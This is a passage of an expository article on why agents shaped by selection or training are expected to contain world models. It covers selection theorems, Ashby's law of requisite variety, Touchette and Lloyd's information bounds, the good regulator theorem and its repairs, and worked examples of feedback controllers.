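# Why trained agents are expected to contain world models

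## What is claimed, and what counts as a world model

A world model is something in an agent, or something an observer could recover from it, that carries information about the state or behavior of the agent's environment. "Agent" here means anything that takes in observations and produces actions, including bacteria and chess programs. Engineers sometimes build world models into their machines on purpose. Many researchers hold the stronger view that any system a selection process picks for doing well in a complicated environment will end up containing a model of that environment, whether or not anybody put one there. A selection process keeps some agents and discards others according to how they perform. Evolution is the obvious example, but most of the recent literature is about the training of neural networks.

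The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early statement of the intuition in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He supposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model so that it can react to situations before they arise. By "model" he meant a physical system with a similar relation-structure to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but adds up oscillations of several frequencies, so its output rises and falls as the water does. Testing a bridge design in the head costs less than building the bridge and sending a train over it, and Craik used the survival value of this kind of testing to explain how the ability to model had grown.

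Craik allowed that a mind might work in other ways, and argued only that modelling is one way that works. That doesn't show modelling is necessary, and the question is still open in control theory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results show only that a controller *can* act optimally by using a world model, or by tracking the probabilities of facts it cannot see, not that it has to. Some people think it doesn't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting in a loop, with no stored representation. The expectation that trained agents contain world models therefore needs an argument, but first we need to make clearer what it means.

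### Two delivery robots

Suppose one delivery robot has memorised the route from its depot to the bakery as a list of turns (left, straight on, straight on, right), while another can drive to any address in town, even when a road has closed overnight. Most people would say that only the second robot has a model of the town. That judgement mixes several questions, and researchers mix them too. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) opens with the complaint that "world model" lacks a precise definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what anyone was arguing about.

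The first question is what the model represents. A **state representation** is an internal record of how the environment is now. The route robot has a minimal one. It counts the turns it has completed on its list, and on a normal morning a count of three means it is beside the church. If someone moves the robot to another street, the count stays the same but no longer matches its location. Li and colleagues define a world model in this sense, as an internal state of the network from which a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified picture of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal state gives its place on a floor plan. Their definition does not require the network to represent what actions lead to, which they leave to later work.

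A **dynamics model** is enough information to predict what follows from each action in each state. For the town, that means information about which junction each road out of each junction leads to. The route robot has no dynamics model, because its list contains no information about what would happen if it turned right at the first junction. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" only in this sense, because an agent could plan with a dynamics model.

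How the agent holds the information is a separate question. An **implicit model** is one that an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent consults it. An observer who saw the any-address robot's first turn from every junction to every address, with various roads closed, could work out much of the street map. The observer would also have to know that the robot is good at its job, because an incompetent robot's turns would not be evidence about the streets. Even the route robot contains a small implicit model, because anyone who reads its list and knows that it works learns that those streets join the depot to the bakery.

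An **explicit model** is a distinct internal part that the agent uses when it chooses actions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one deliberately. They trained a large network to model the environment, then trained a small controller to act using that model.

The description above doesn't settle whether the any-address robot has an explicit model. Suppose the town has 100 junctions, an address at each, and 200 roads, of which at most one is closed at any time. One engineer stores the 200 roads and has the robot search them afresh for each delivery. Another stores a lookup table with one turn for every combination of junction, address and closure, which comes to 100 × 100 × 201, or about two million entries. The two robots drive identically, and an observer could extract the same map from both, but only the first has a map stored inside it. Li and colleagues would not call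 the table a model; their example is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences. Richens and colleagues look only at what the policy determines, and by that test the table does as well as the map. They also state that their result shows that a model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

Finding a world model inside a network does not show that the network uses it. A network might hold an accurate floor plan in one group of neurons while its output depends entirely on another group. Li and colleagues therefore add a causal test, in which they alter the internal state and check whether the output changes as it would if the world had changed. They also want to exclude cases where the same simple function could recover the state of the world from the raw input. For example, finding a robot's coordinates in its circuits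 shows little if the robot gets them from a satellite receiver.

### The vocabulary of the arguments

A **policy** is the rule that maps an agent's observations, and its goal if it has one, to its actions. The lookup-table robot's policy is its table. A policy may be deterministic or involve chance, as when a robot takes the bridge with 75% probability.

The **transition function**, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ for every present state s and action a. For example, if the robot is at the foot of an icy ramp, the action "drive up" might put it at the top with probability 0.9 and leave it at the foot with probability 0.1. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of this function as a world model if all its probabilities are within a stated error of the true ones.

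**Regret** measures how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Nayebi defines it as 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* is the best achievable chance. If the bridge gets the parcel there on time 80% of the time and the tunnel 40%, then a robot that takes the bridge three days out of four succeeds 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4). Its regret is 1 − 0.7/0.8, or 12.5%. Measuring regret requires no assumption about what goes on inside the agent, which is why the theorems tend to start from it.

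**Partial observability** means that an agent's current observation does not determine the state of the environment. If the robot's camera shows a green door and two houses in town have green doors, the image alone does not show which house it is. The robot can work that out if it remembers having just crossed the river.

**Entropy** measures uncertainty about a variable in bits and equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible values. If exactly one of four roads is closed and each is equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the closed one. **Mutual information** is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the robot learns that the closed road is one of the two north of the river, its uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so it has gained 1 bit of information about the closure.

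The measure also applies to policies, so it can quantify an implicit model. Suppose that one of two bridges is faster, and that an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the faster one before watching the robot. The observer learns 1 bit about the town from a robot that always takes the faster bridge, nothing from one that flips a coin, and about 0.53 bits from one that chooses correctly 90% of the time. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, apply the same idea to whole environments. They ask how much an observer learns about the transition function from being told that a certain policy is optimal, and they make no claim about the form a model inside the agent must take.

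### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who posts as johnswentworth, has tried to turn the expectation into a research programme. He came to it from biology and finance. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalls that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its surroundings and using it to make decisions. Their equations for the bacterium are a large dynamical system with some feedback loops, in which no term is labelled as the model. He wanted a way to get from the equations to what the biologists were describing.

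His proposal, set out in *Selection Theorems* (2021), was to look for a certain kind of mathematical result. A selection theorem shows what properties agents will have if something selects them for performance in a broad class of environments. It need not mention selection. It can describe what the best-performing agents have in common, and leave it to a separate argument that evolution or training gets anywhere near the best. (That separate argument can fail even when the theorem is sound.)

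Wentworth calls the set of properties he cares about an agent's type signature. In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns; a route-finder, for instance, takes a map and two addresses and returns a list of turns. For an agent, he wants to know what its main components are, what data structure could represent each, how the components connect with one another and with the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying molecules or network weights. About world models in particular, he asks whether the agent has none, one or several; what data structure can represent a model, usually a probability distribution; which physical things, if any, its variables correspond to; and how the model relates to the physical material it is made of. A proof that shows only that a model exists leaves most of these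 questions open.

Wentworth takes his starting point for the type of a whole agent from Scott Garrabrant's post *(A → B) → A*, whose title is the proposal. A stands for actions, B stands for outcomes, and an arrow means a function from one to the other. So A → B takes an action and returns the outcome it leads to, and the agent takes that whole function as its input and returns an action. The rule "take whichever action scores highest" has this shape, with scores as the outcomes. In his follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth reads the inner arrow, A → B, as the agent's own model. On this reading, the action depends on a model of later events and not on the events themselves, so nothing runs backwards in time.

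A small example shows how much one choice reveals about such an agent's model. At a junction the robot can go left, straight on or right, and each option will make the parcel either punctual or late, so there are eight possible models. The robot takes the first punctual option in that order, and goes left if all three are late. Five of the eight models therefore send it left, two send it straight on and one sends it right. With eight models and only three actions, some models must lead to the same action. If the models are equally likely, one turn reveals on average about 1.3 of the 3 bits needed to identify the robot's model. To identify the whole model, an observer has to watch the robot make many different choices.

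The formula is also ambiguous, as a later post, *riffing on the agent type*, points out. The inner arrow could be the agent's belief about what its actions do, or the actual link between actions and outcomes. Garrabrant remarks that gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, looks roughly like an instance of his type, since it takes in how small changes to the network would change the score and returns a change to make. On that reading, the training procedure responds to consequences, but the network it produces may still have only memorised a list of turns.

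Even on the other reading, the agent's beliefs can be false. A commenter on Garrabrant's post distinguishes the outcome the agent predicts for its chosen action from the outcome it gets. Selection acts on the outcome it gets, so an error in the model that never changes a choice has no effect on performance, and performance alone gives no reason to expect selection to remove it.

### Behaviour and structure

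A behavioural claim is about what an agent does, and a structural claim is about how it is organised internally. The programme's goal is to establish structural claims. Wentworth says the problem he finds most interesting is whether evolved agents have separate internal modules for world models, goals and search. He suspects they do, at least for large agents in complex environments, partly because he expects selection to favour broad optima and modular designs. But as he acknowledges, most existing theorems are about optimality. They show that a system performs suboptimally unless it behaves *as if* it had a certain type signature, and both of the any-address robots behave as if they had a map.

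Internal structure matters even when two agents have behaved the same so far, because it affects how they will act in situations nobody has tried. If two roads close at once, the robot with the stored map searches again and finds a way round, while the lookup table has no entry for the case. A table for every combination of closures would need an entry for each of 2²⁰⁰ patterns, which no memory could hold. Limits on memory may therefore eventually tie structure to behaviour. A theorem about structure would still have to be qualified with "most" or "probably", because for any finite list of tests, some table passes them all.

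Coherence theorems, the best-known example of the form, concern an agent that accepts and refuses bets. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. The theorems show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the largest total. In Wentworth's terms, the components are a utility function and a probability distribution, the connections are bets and observations, and the link to the physical agent is only behavioural equivalence. The agent acts as though it had these two components, but the theorems do not establish whether anything inside it resembles either.

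Even a weak theorem comes with a list of the conditions under which its conclusion holds, whereas an informal argument can persuade people for decades without one. (The good regulator theorem of 1970, a standard citation for the claim that control requires a model, is an example.) Wentworth's interview gives an example from finance. Nobody can reliably extract free money from an ideal market, so by the coherence theorems the market ought to be an expected-utility maximiser, but economists have shown that in general it isn't. Wentworth traced the contradiction to an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on the path taken. Traders who jointly hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares might later hold 150 of each. Depending on how they got there, they might then swap one for one or two for one, because some paths leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple and others leave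 it with people who like Google. In the discussion under johnswentworth's original post, a reviewer posting as DragonGod lists two further assumptions: that preferences never change over time, and that the agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. People don't reliably meet either condition.

A further limit of coherence theorems, which matters more for world models, is that the beliefs they attribute to an agent can fit its behaviour and still be wildly false about its environment. Coherence theorems are representation theorems, which start from an agent's choices and work back to beliefs and values that would make sense of them. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the classic example. Richens and colleagues object to treating such beliefs as the agent's world model, using the case of a policy that picks every action at random. Beliefs and a utility function may well be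 fitted to that policy, but an agent can act at random without learning anything about its environment.

Richens and colleagues start from different evidence. They assume that the agent succeeds, to a stated degree, at tasks in the real environment, and then try to recover the environment's true transition function from its policy. Their argument depends on that success, because an agent can be coherent without having accurate beliefs. If a delivery robot with a badly wrong map takes the turn its map recommends at every junction, its choices can be perfectly coherent. Savage's theorem then implies that it has a full set of beliefs about the streets, even though it will deliver few parcels.

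## Why controlling a system seems to require a model of it

Suppose a drone has to set parcels down on a doorstep in a crosswind. If the wind pushes it three metres to the right on Monday and five on Tuesday, no single correction will work on both days. The correction has to vary with the wind, so someone could work out how the wind had blown from a log of the drone's corrections. Something in the drone therefore carries information about its surroundings. This argument comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of regulation in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby, a British researcher in the field, stated an early exact form of it, the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s.

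In terms of entropy, the law is

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(action).

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the controller acts, and perfect control would reduce it to zero. The law holds provided that, under any fixed action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

Suppose the wind pushes the drone between 0 and 7 whole metres to the right, with all eight distances equally likely. The push then has 3 bits of entropy. The controller can only do nothing or shift one metre left, so its actions have at most 1 bit, and at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the landing spot must remain. It reaches that minimum by shifting whenever the push is an odd number of metres, which makes the parcels land 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres from the doorstep with equal probability. If it could shift left by any of these eight distances, it could hit the doorstep every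 time.

The proof is short, and it yields something stronger than the law. Once the action is fixed, the wind and the landing spot determine each other, so a person who knows the action is exactly as uncertain about the one as about the other: H(outcome | action) = H(disturbance | action). By the definition of mutual information, the right-hand side equals H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; action). And knowing the action can't, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome, so H(outcome) is at least H(outcome | action). Together these give

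H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; action).

Ashby's version follows from the version with mutual information, because an action can't carry more information about the wind than its own entropy. But the version with mutual information is closer to the original intuition, because variety in a drone's actions helps only if it tracks the wind. A drone that shifts by a random whole number of metres from 0 to 7 has 3 bits of variety in its actions, yet it will scatter parcels more widely than a drone that does nothing.

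The condition excludes many real situations. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives Ashby's slogan, "only variety can destroy variety", but also subtracts a term K from the right-hand side of the law to account for buffering, the passive reduction of variety. A funnel-shaped landing pad would be a buffer for the drone, since parcels that landed metres apart would slide to the same spot. Living things also rely on buffering. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity because blind movement is normally enough to find somewhere better.

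### How much a sensor can add

A result from 2000 covers environments with and without buffers. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that sense the state of a system with controllers that act without looking. Engineers call these closed-loop and open-loop control. Write X for the state at the start, C for the controller's internal state, which fixes its action, and X′ for the state one step later. Their bound is

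H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open is the largest fall in entropy that any controller could achieve without sensing. Each bit that a controller gathers about the state can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond the best that blind control could do.

Their standard example is a system whose state is a single bit and a controller with two actions, keep and flip. Neither action reduces the bit's entropy, because flipping only swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1. Choosing between the actions at random doesn't reduce it either, so ΔH_open is zero. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller has a sensor that reads it correctly 90% of the time. The sensor supplies about 0.53 bits of information. If the controller keeps the bit when the sensor reads 0 and flips it when the sensor reads 1, the bit ends at 0 with probability 0.9. Its entropy falls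 from 1 bit to about 0.47, a drop of 0.53, which is the most the bound allows.

A later proof by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, groups the occasions by what the controller does. Whenever C has a given value c, the controller applies one fixed action to states with probabilities p(x | c). A blind controller could have applied the same action to a system that started with those probabilities, so entropy falls by at most ΔH_open on these occasions. Averaging over c gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH_open. Adding I(X; C) to both sides turns H(X | C) into H(X). Since H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | C), it follows that H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

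If every fixed action sends different states to different outcomes, ΔH_open is zero and the bound becomes the mutual-information form of Ashby's law. ΔH_open plays the role of K, and it also covers actions that erase differences between states, such as pressing a reset button. A controller with a reset button needs no information about the state, so the theorem implies nothing about what that controller contains.

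A chaotic system is the opposite case. In one that Touchette and Lloyd analysed, every available action enlarges small differences between states, and ΔH_open is negative. If each step doubles the width of the interval in which the state might lie, uncertainty grows by 1 bit per step, and a controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step to stop that growth.

ΔH_open is the best that blind control can achieve from *any* starting distribution, including ones that the controller never faces, because the proof compares the controller with a blind one acting on p(x | c). *Proof Explained*, a LessWrong post about the theorem, shows why the more natural comparison, with blind control from the same starting distribution, fails. In its example, the state is a string of five bits and the controller enters a string of its own. If the two match, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, it becomes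 one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose only two strings ever occur, with equal probability. A controller that sees which one has come up gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller has to guess, and half the time it guesses wrong and randomises the state, so entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5 bits. The controller with 1 bit of information therefore ends with about 3.5 bits less entropy than the blind one.

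So the claim that one bit of sensing gives one bit of control holds only with Touchette and Lloyd's baseline. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a single observed bit can unlock. Using a different measure of optimisation, the pseudonymous dr s (2023) answered in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that the number can be arbitrarily large.

The bound can also be read in the other direction, as a selection theorem. If a policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, its actions must carry at least the difference in information about the state. How much this reveals depends on the environment. In a milder version of the string game, a mismatch leaves the state unchanged, and the best blind policy removes 1 bit. Suppose a policy reads the first four bits and always guesses that the last is a 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, it reduces the entropy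 from 5 bits to 2.83, so an observer can infer that its actions carry at least 1.17 bits about the state, although they actually carry 4. Testing the same policy only on strings that end in 1 raises the guaranteed minimum to 3 bits. In the harsh version of the game, where mismatches randomise the state and ΔH_open is 0, the same test gives the full 4 bits.

The theorem does not require an optimal policy, which evolution and training seldom produce. It still applies to a mediocre agent, but its conclusion is weaker.

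### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem is thirty years older than Touchette and Lloyd's bound and makes a bolder claim. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". Engineers had been building models of air traffic and of the hormones of pregnant sheep because they thought a model might help. If a model was necessary, they could stop worrying that the effort was wasted. Brain science would also gain a theoretical foundation, since a brain that regulates its owner's survival successfully and efficiently would have to learn by forming models of its environment.

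In Conant and Ashby's set-up, S is what happens in the system, R is what the regulator does, and the outcome Z is a fixed function of the two, Z = ψ(R, S). When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby considered defining success as reaching one of a set of good outcomes, or as keeping a numerical error small. They chose instead to make the entropy of Z as low as possible, partly because entropy also applies to outcomes that can only be classified, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

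Conant and Ashby also distinguished two ways for a regulator to get its information. A centre in a cow's brain increases heat production after the cow's blood has cooled. They called this error-controlled regulation and considered it primitive, because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. Ordinarily, the cow's skin senses the cold air first, and its body responds before the blood temperature drops. This is cause-controlled regulation, which they mostly had in mind and which can in principle be perfect.

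The theorem rests on a lemma that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, then every action it might take in a given state of the system leads to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state it sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. It could then shift a little probability from whichever outcome is rarer overall to the more common one. Making two probabilities more unequal while keeping their sum the same always lowers entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal.

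The lemma still allows a regulator to choose randomly between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as needless complexity, so their last step is to keep one of the actions in each state and drop the others, which does not increase the entropy. The resulting regulator has exactly one action for each state, so it defines a function h from S to R. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and this is the sense in which the regulator "is a model". Conant and Ashby describe its actions as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

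Conant and Ashby knew that their argument depended heavily on the word "model". A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model, but small changes lead from it to relief maps with exaggerated mountains, and then to subway maps that get only the connections right. They found no natural point at which to stop calling such things models. They also raised the worry that their title could be made true just by adjusting definitions, and answered that their case was coherent enough to deserve stating.

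Two small tables show how little the definition asks for. Let S and R each take the values 0, 1 and 2, with the three states equally likely. In the additive system, the outcome is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3:

| Z = S + R (mod 3) | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

To hold the outcome at 0, the regulator must take action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. If it instead chose between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability in state 1, the outcome would be 0 five times in six and 2 otherwise, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always taking action 2 there would reduce the entropy to zero, as the lemma implies. Two other perfect regulators hold the outcome at 1 and at 2. All three use a different action in each state, so an observer can tell the state from the action, and it seems fair to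 say that these regulators mirror the system.

In the product system, the outcome is S × R:

| Z = S × R | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A regulator that always takes action 0 gets outcome 0 every time, and no regulator can do better. It has one action for each state, so it satisfies the theorem and counts as a model of the system, even though it would behave the same way with no connection to the system. A regulator that takes action 2 in state 0 and action 0 in every other state does equally well, and is equally simple by Conant and Ashby's standard, since neither chooses actions at random. By any ordinary standard, the constant one is simpler. If a selection process favours simple machinery as well as performance, in this system it favours the regulator with no information about the state.

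The additive system meets the condition of Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety, but the product system does not. In the additive system, different states give different outcomes under any fixed action, so perfect control requires log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of mutual information between state and action. In the product system, action 0 gives the same outcome in every state. The mirroring in the additive system therefore follows from requisite variety, and the good regulator theorem adds only that the regulator does not choose its actions at random. The paper's abstract describes an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence between regulator and system, but the proof establishes only a function from states to actions, which may send every state to the same action.

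### Regulators that see only evidence

Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) suggests that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. Part of his complaint is that a regulator that passes its input through unchanged, an identity function, counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. He also objects that Conant and Ashby discuss a regulator that has to interpret information about the disturbance, but the regulator in their proof chooses its action directly from the system's state, S, which it knows perfectly. If modelling means inferring the state from incomplete information, the regulator in the proof has nothing to model.

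His first repair gives the regulator only some evidence X about the state. Suppose first that X determines the state, as when a camera image shows unambiguously which house the delivery robot has reached. The image also records the weather and the time of day. The repaired theorem implies that the simplest optimal regulator's action depends only on the house, which is a real constraint because the robot receives only pixels.

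When the evidence leaves some doubt about the state, as it usually does, Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. After seeing evidence x, the regulator chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and x enters that calculation only through the posterior, P(S | X = x), the probability of each state given the evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the regulator gains nothing by responding to them differently. The simplest optimal regulator therefore chooses its action based only on the posterior.

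Suppose a warning light on the main road and a queue of cars on the riverside road each make it 80% likely that the bridge is closed. The simplest optimal robot does the same thing in either case, so it behaves just like a robot that computes the 80% and decides from that number alone. But it may not contain that number. A lookup table with the entries "light: take the tunnel" and "queue: take the tunnel" would behave the same way, and Wentworth says explicitly that this repair shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that uses a model.

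Nor can an observer recover the posterior from the action. If a police cordon makes a closure 95% likely, the robot will presumably take the tunnel again, so its action doesn't distinguish 95% from 80%. (Wentworth's main result, the two-stage "gooder regulator" theorem, is meant to close this gap, by requiring the regulator to store information before it learns which decision it will face.)

He left open whether the repair works for entropy, the quantity Conant and Ashby's regulator was meant to minimize. A regulator that maximizes expected utility can find the best response to each piece of evidence separately. Entropy depends on all the outcomes taken together, so the best response to one piece of evidence depends on what the regulator does about the others. Suppose there are two equally common pieces of evidence, and on either one the regulator can bring about outcome A for certain or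 outcome B for certain. Either choice leaves no uncertainty for that piece of evidence taken alone, but a regulator that picks A on one and B on the other leaves one bit of uncertainty overall.

Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) shows that this difficulty can be overcome. Suppose the regulator's behaviour is fixed for every piece of evidence but one, where it takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of two distributions, with weights q and 1 − q. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. The entropy is therefore lowest at q = 0 or q = 1, unless both actions lead to the same distribution, in which case randomising is needless. So if an optimal regulator doesn't randomise needlessly, its action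 is a deterministic function of its evidence. Similarly, responding differently to two pieces of evidence with the same posterior amounts to randomising over a single case, so it either raises the entropy or serves no purpose.

Harwood's proof also drops some of the original theorem's restrictions. The regulator may see only part of the state, such as the first five bits of a ten-bit string, and outcomes may depend partly on chance. Several outcome distributions may tie for the lowest entropy, a case Conant and Ashby ruled out for convenience. Harwood describes the conclusions of his proof, the original theorem and Wentworth's first repair as behavioural, not structural. He also notes that in some set-ups the function from evidence to action is trivial, because the regulator takes the same action whatever the evidence.

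### Objections from control theory

In the comments under Harwood's post, a reader who thinks about control systems asked for one practical example of a system the theorem applies to. The theorem's set-up doesn't include time, whereas a regulator's job is to keep something steady over time. The regulator can't observe the outcome it is supposed to control, and the outcome doesn't feed back into the system. Low entropy requires only that outcomes cluster, not that they cluster in the right place. A room thermostat keeps a room at whatever temperature the user sets "without modelling or learning anything", the commenter wrote, and falls outside the theorem along with the rest of control theory.

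Harwood conceded much of this. He called the set-up a toy model and doubted that he could find a practical example that would meet every objection. He suggested handling time by treating the set-up as one step of a process that repeats without memory, and pointed to a separate result, the internal model principle, for systems that change continuously. He defended the low-entropy target by arguing that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat that let the room range from −25 to 75 degrees could average 25, but a better one would keep it in a narrow band around 25. The commenter replied that a worse thermostat could keep it in an equally narrow band around 40.

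The complaint about the target is correct, but it barely weakens the inference from control to information. The additive system has three perfect regulators, one for each outcome, and entropy doesn't distinguish the one the user wants from the other two, but all three mirror the state. A controller that reliably holds one outcome has low outcome entropy, so the lower bounds on information apply to it too. Touchette and Lloyd likewise call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, while granting that control takes more than that. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies such ideas to turbulent flow, Delvenne and Sandberg have extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions.

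The thermostat is a harder example to dismiss. Conant and Ashby would call it error-controlled, because it acts only after the room has cooled. They regarded such devices as a primitive fallback, but the commenter treats them as the central case of control. If much regulation works by correcting errors, a theorem about regulators that directly sense the cause of a disturbance is a poor guide to what regulators in general contain.

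### State without dynamics

Even where the theorems apply, the information they require is about the present state. In Touchette and Lloyd's bound, I(X; C) measures how much the controller's internal state depends on the state of the system, so a controller with this information represents the state in a minimal sense. The representation needn't cover the whole state or be stored in a separate part of the controller. The additive regulator, for example, records the state only in the action it takes.

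A dynamics model would also include the outcomes of actions not taken. The function ψ, which maps states and actions to outcomes, is given as part of the problem, and the theorems identify which regulators suit it without requiring a regulator to contain it. Someone who watched the additive regulator hold the outcome at 0 could fill in three of the nine cells in its table, the ones for the actions it takes. Those three cells are an implicit model of a small part of the dynamics. The other six could hold any values, because the regulator is already perfect and no values there would allow a better one.

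Good control requires actions that suit the dynamics, and information about the state doesn't guarantee such actions. In the milder string game, a policy that reads all five bits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of information about the state, but it never matches the state and so removes no entropy. *Proof Explained* leaves to further work whether a similar theorem could capture a policy's modelling of the dynamics as well as its knowledge of the state.

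Conant and Ashby's claim about the brain depends on this missing step. They wrote that a successful and efficient brain must *learn* by forming models, but their proof covers only a finished regulator and a fixed ψ, not learning. The regulator may have been found by trying out rules and keeping one that worked. That process could produce a drone with a wind gauge wired straight to its rudder. The rudder angle carries information about the wind, but nothing on board records where the drone would have gone at a different angle.

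## What simple feedback controllers contain

Most working controllers have no sensor, such as a wind gauge, that measures disturbances directly. A thermostat or a car's cruise control senses only the error, the gap between the quantity it controls and the target, and acts to shrink it. These devices are a fair test of the idea that control requires a model, and the simplest can be analyzed by hand.

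### A running total of errors

Let x be the number of metres by which a hovering drone is to the right of the doorstep. In each time step the controller moves the drone by u and the wind moves it by d, so its next position is

x′ = x + u + d.

Suppose the wind is steady at d = 1, and the controller can measure x but not d. An obvious rule is to push back in proportion to the error, say u = −0.5x. Starting from the doorstep, the drone drifts to 1 metre, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. This controller pushes only when there is an error, and only an error of 2 produces the push of −1 that cancels the wind.

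Under the rule u = −kx, the error settles at 1/k, so a stronger response leaves a smaller error. But from k = 2 upwards the drone overshoots so badly that it never settles, so this rule can't make it settle within half a metre of its target. In general, error feedback alone can make the final error small only by responding strongly, and making the error exactly zero requires an extra component. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) traces this lesson to the engineers of the 1930s.

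Here the extra component can be a single stored number z, the running total of the errors so far. The rules become

z′ = z + x and u = −0.5x − 0.1z.

At first the drone drifts much as before, reaching 1.65 metres on the third step. But while the error is positive, the total grows, and the push grows with it. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and the drone then stays still only if 0.1z equals the wind. So x settles at 0 and z at 10. Engineers call this integral control, the "I" in the widely used PID controller.

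The controller has no wind sensor, yet you can tell from z how hard the wind is blowing. In a wind of 2, z settles at 20, and a wind from the other side makes it negative. So z is a state representation of the wind. It also passes the kind of causal test that Li and colleagues ask for. If someone sets z to 20 while the wind is still 1, the drone pushes as if against a wind of 2, until the resulting errors bring z back to 10. The controller has to store this information, because once the drone is over the doorstep its sensor reads 0 whatever the wind, but the right push is −1 in a wind of 1 and −2 in a wind of 2.

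When the error is zero, the rule for z reduces to z′ = z, which has the same form as the rule for a constant wind, d′ = d. In this sense, an engineer who gives the controller a running total also builds in a model of constant disturbances, and the errors only set the model's level.

Cancelling gusts requires a different model. Suppose the wind repeats every six steps, with the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. With the running total, the error oscillates with an amplitude of about 1.28 metres, slightly more than the 1.15 metres without it. To hold the error at zero, the controller would have to produce the pushes −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and so on while its sensor reads 0 at every step. A running total can't do that, because it stays constant when there is no error. The controller needs a part that keeps oscillating at the wind's frequency without any input.

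In this sequence of gusts, each value equals the previous one minus the one before that. A controller can continue the pattern if it remembers its last two pushes and its last two errors:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₋₂ − 2xₜ + 2xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂.

With this rule the error reaches zero on the third step and stays there. The last three terms soon vanish, and each push then depends on the previous two in the same way that each gust does. The early errors set the size and timing of the pushes' oscillation, but the formula fixed its frequency from the start. So if the gusts repeat every eight steps instead of six, an error with an amplitude of 0.41 metres remains. A constant wind of 1 leaves a constant error of 1.

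### The internal model principle

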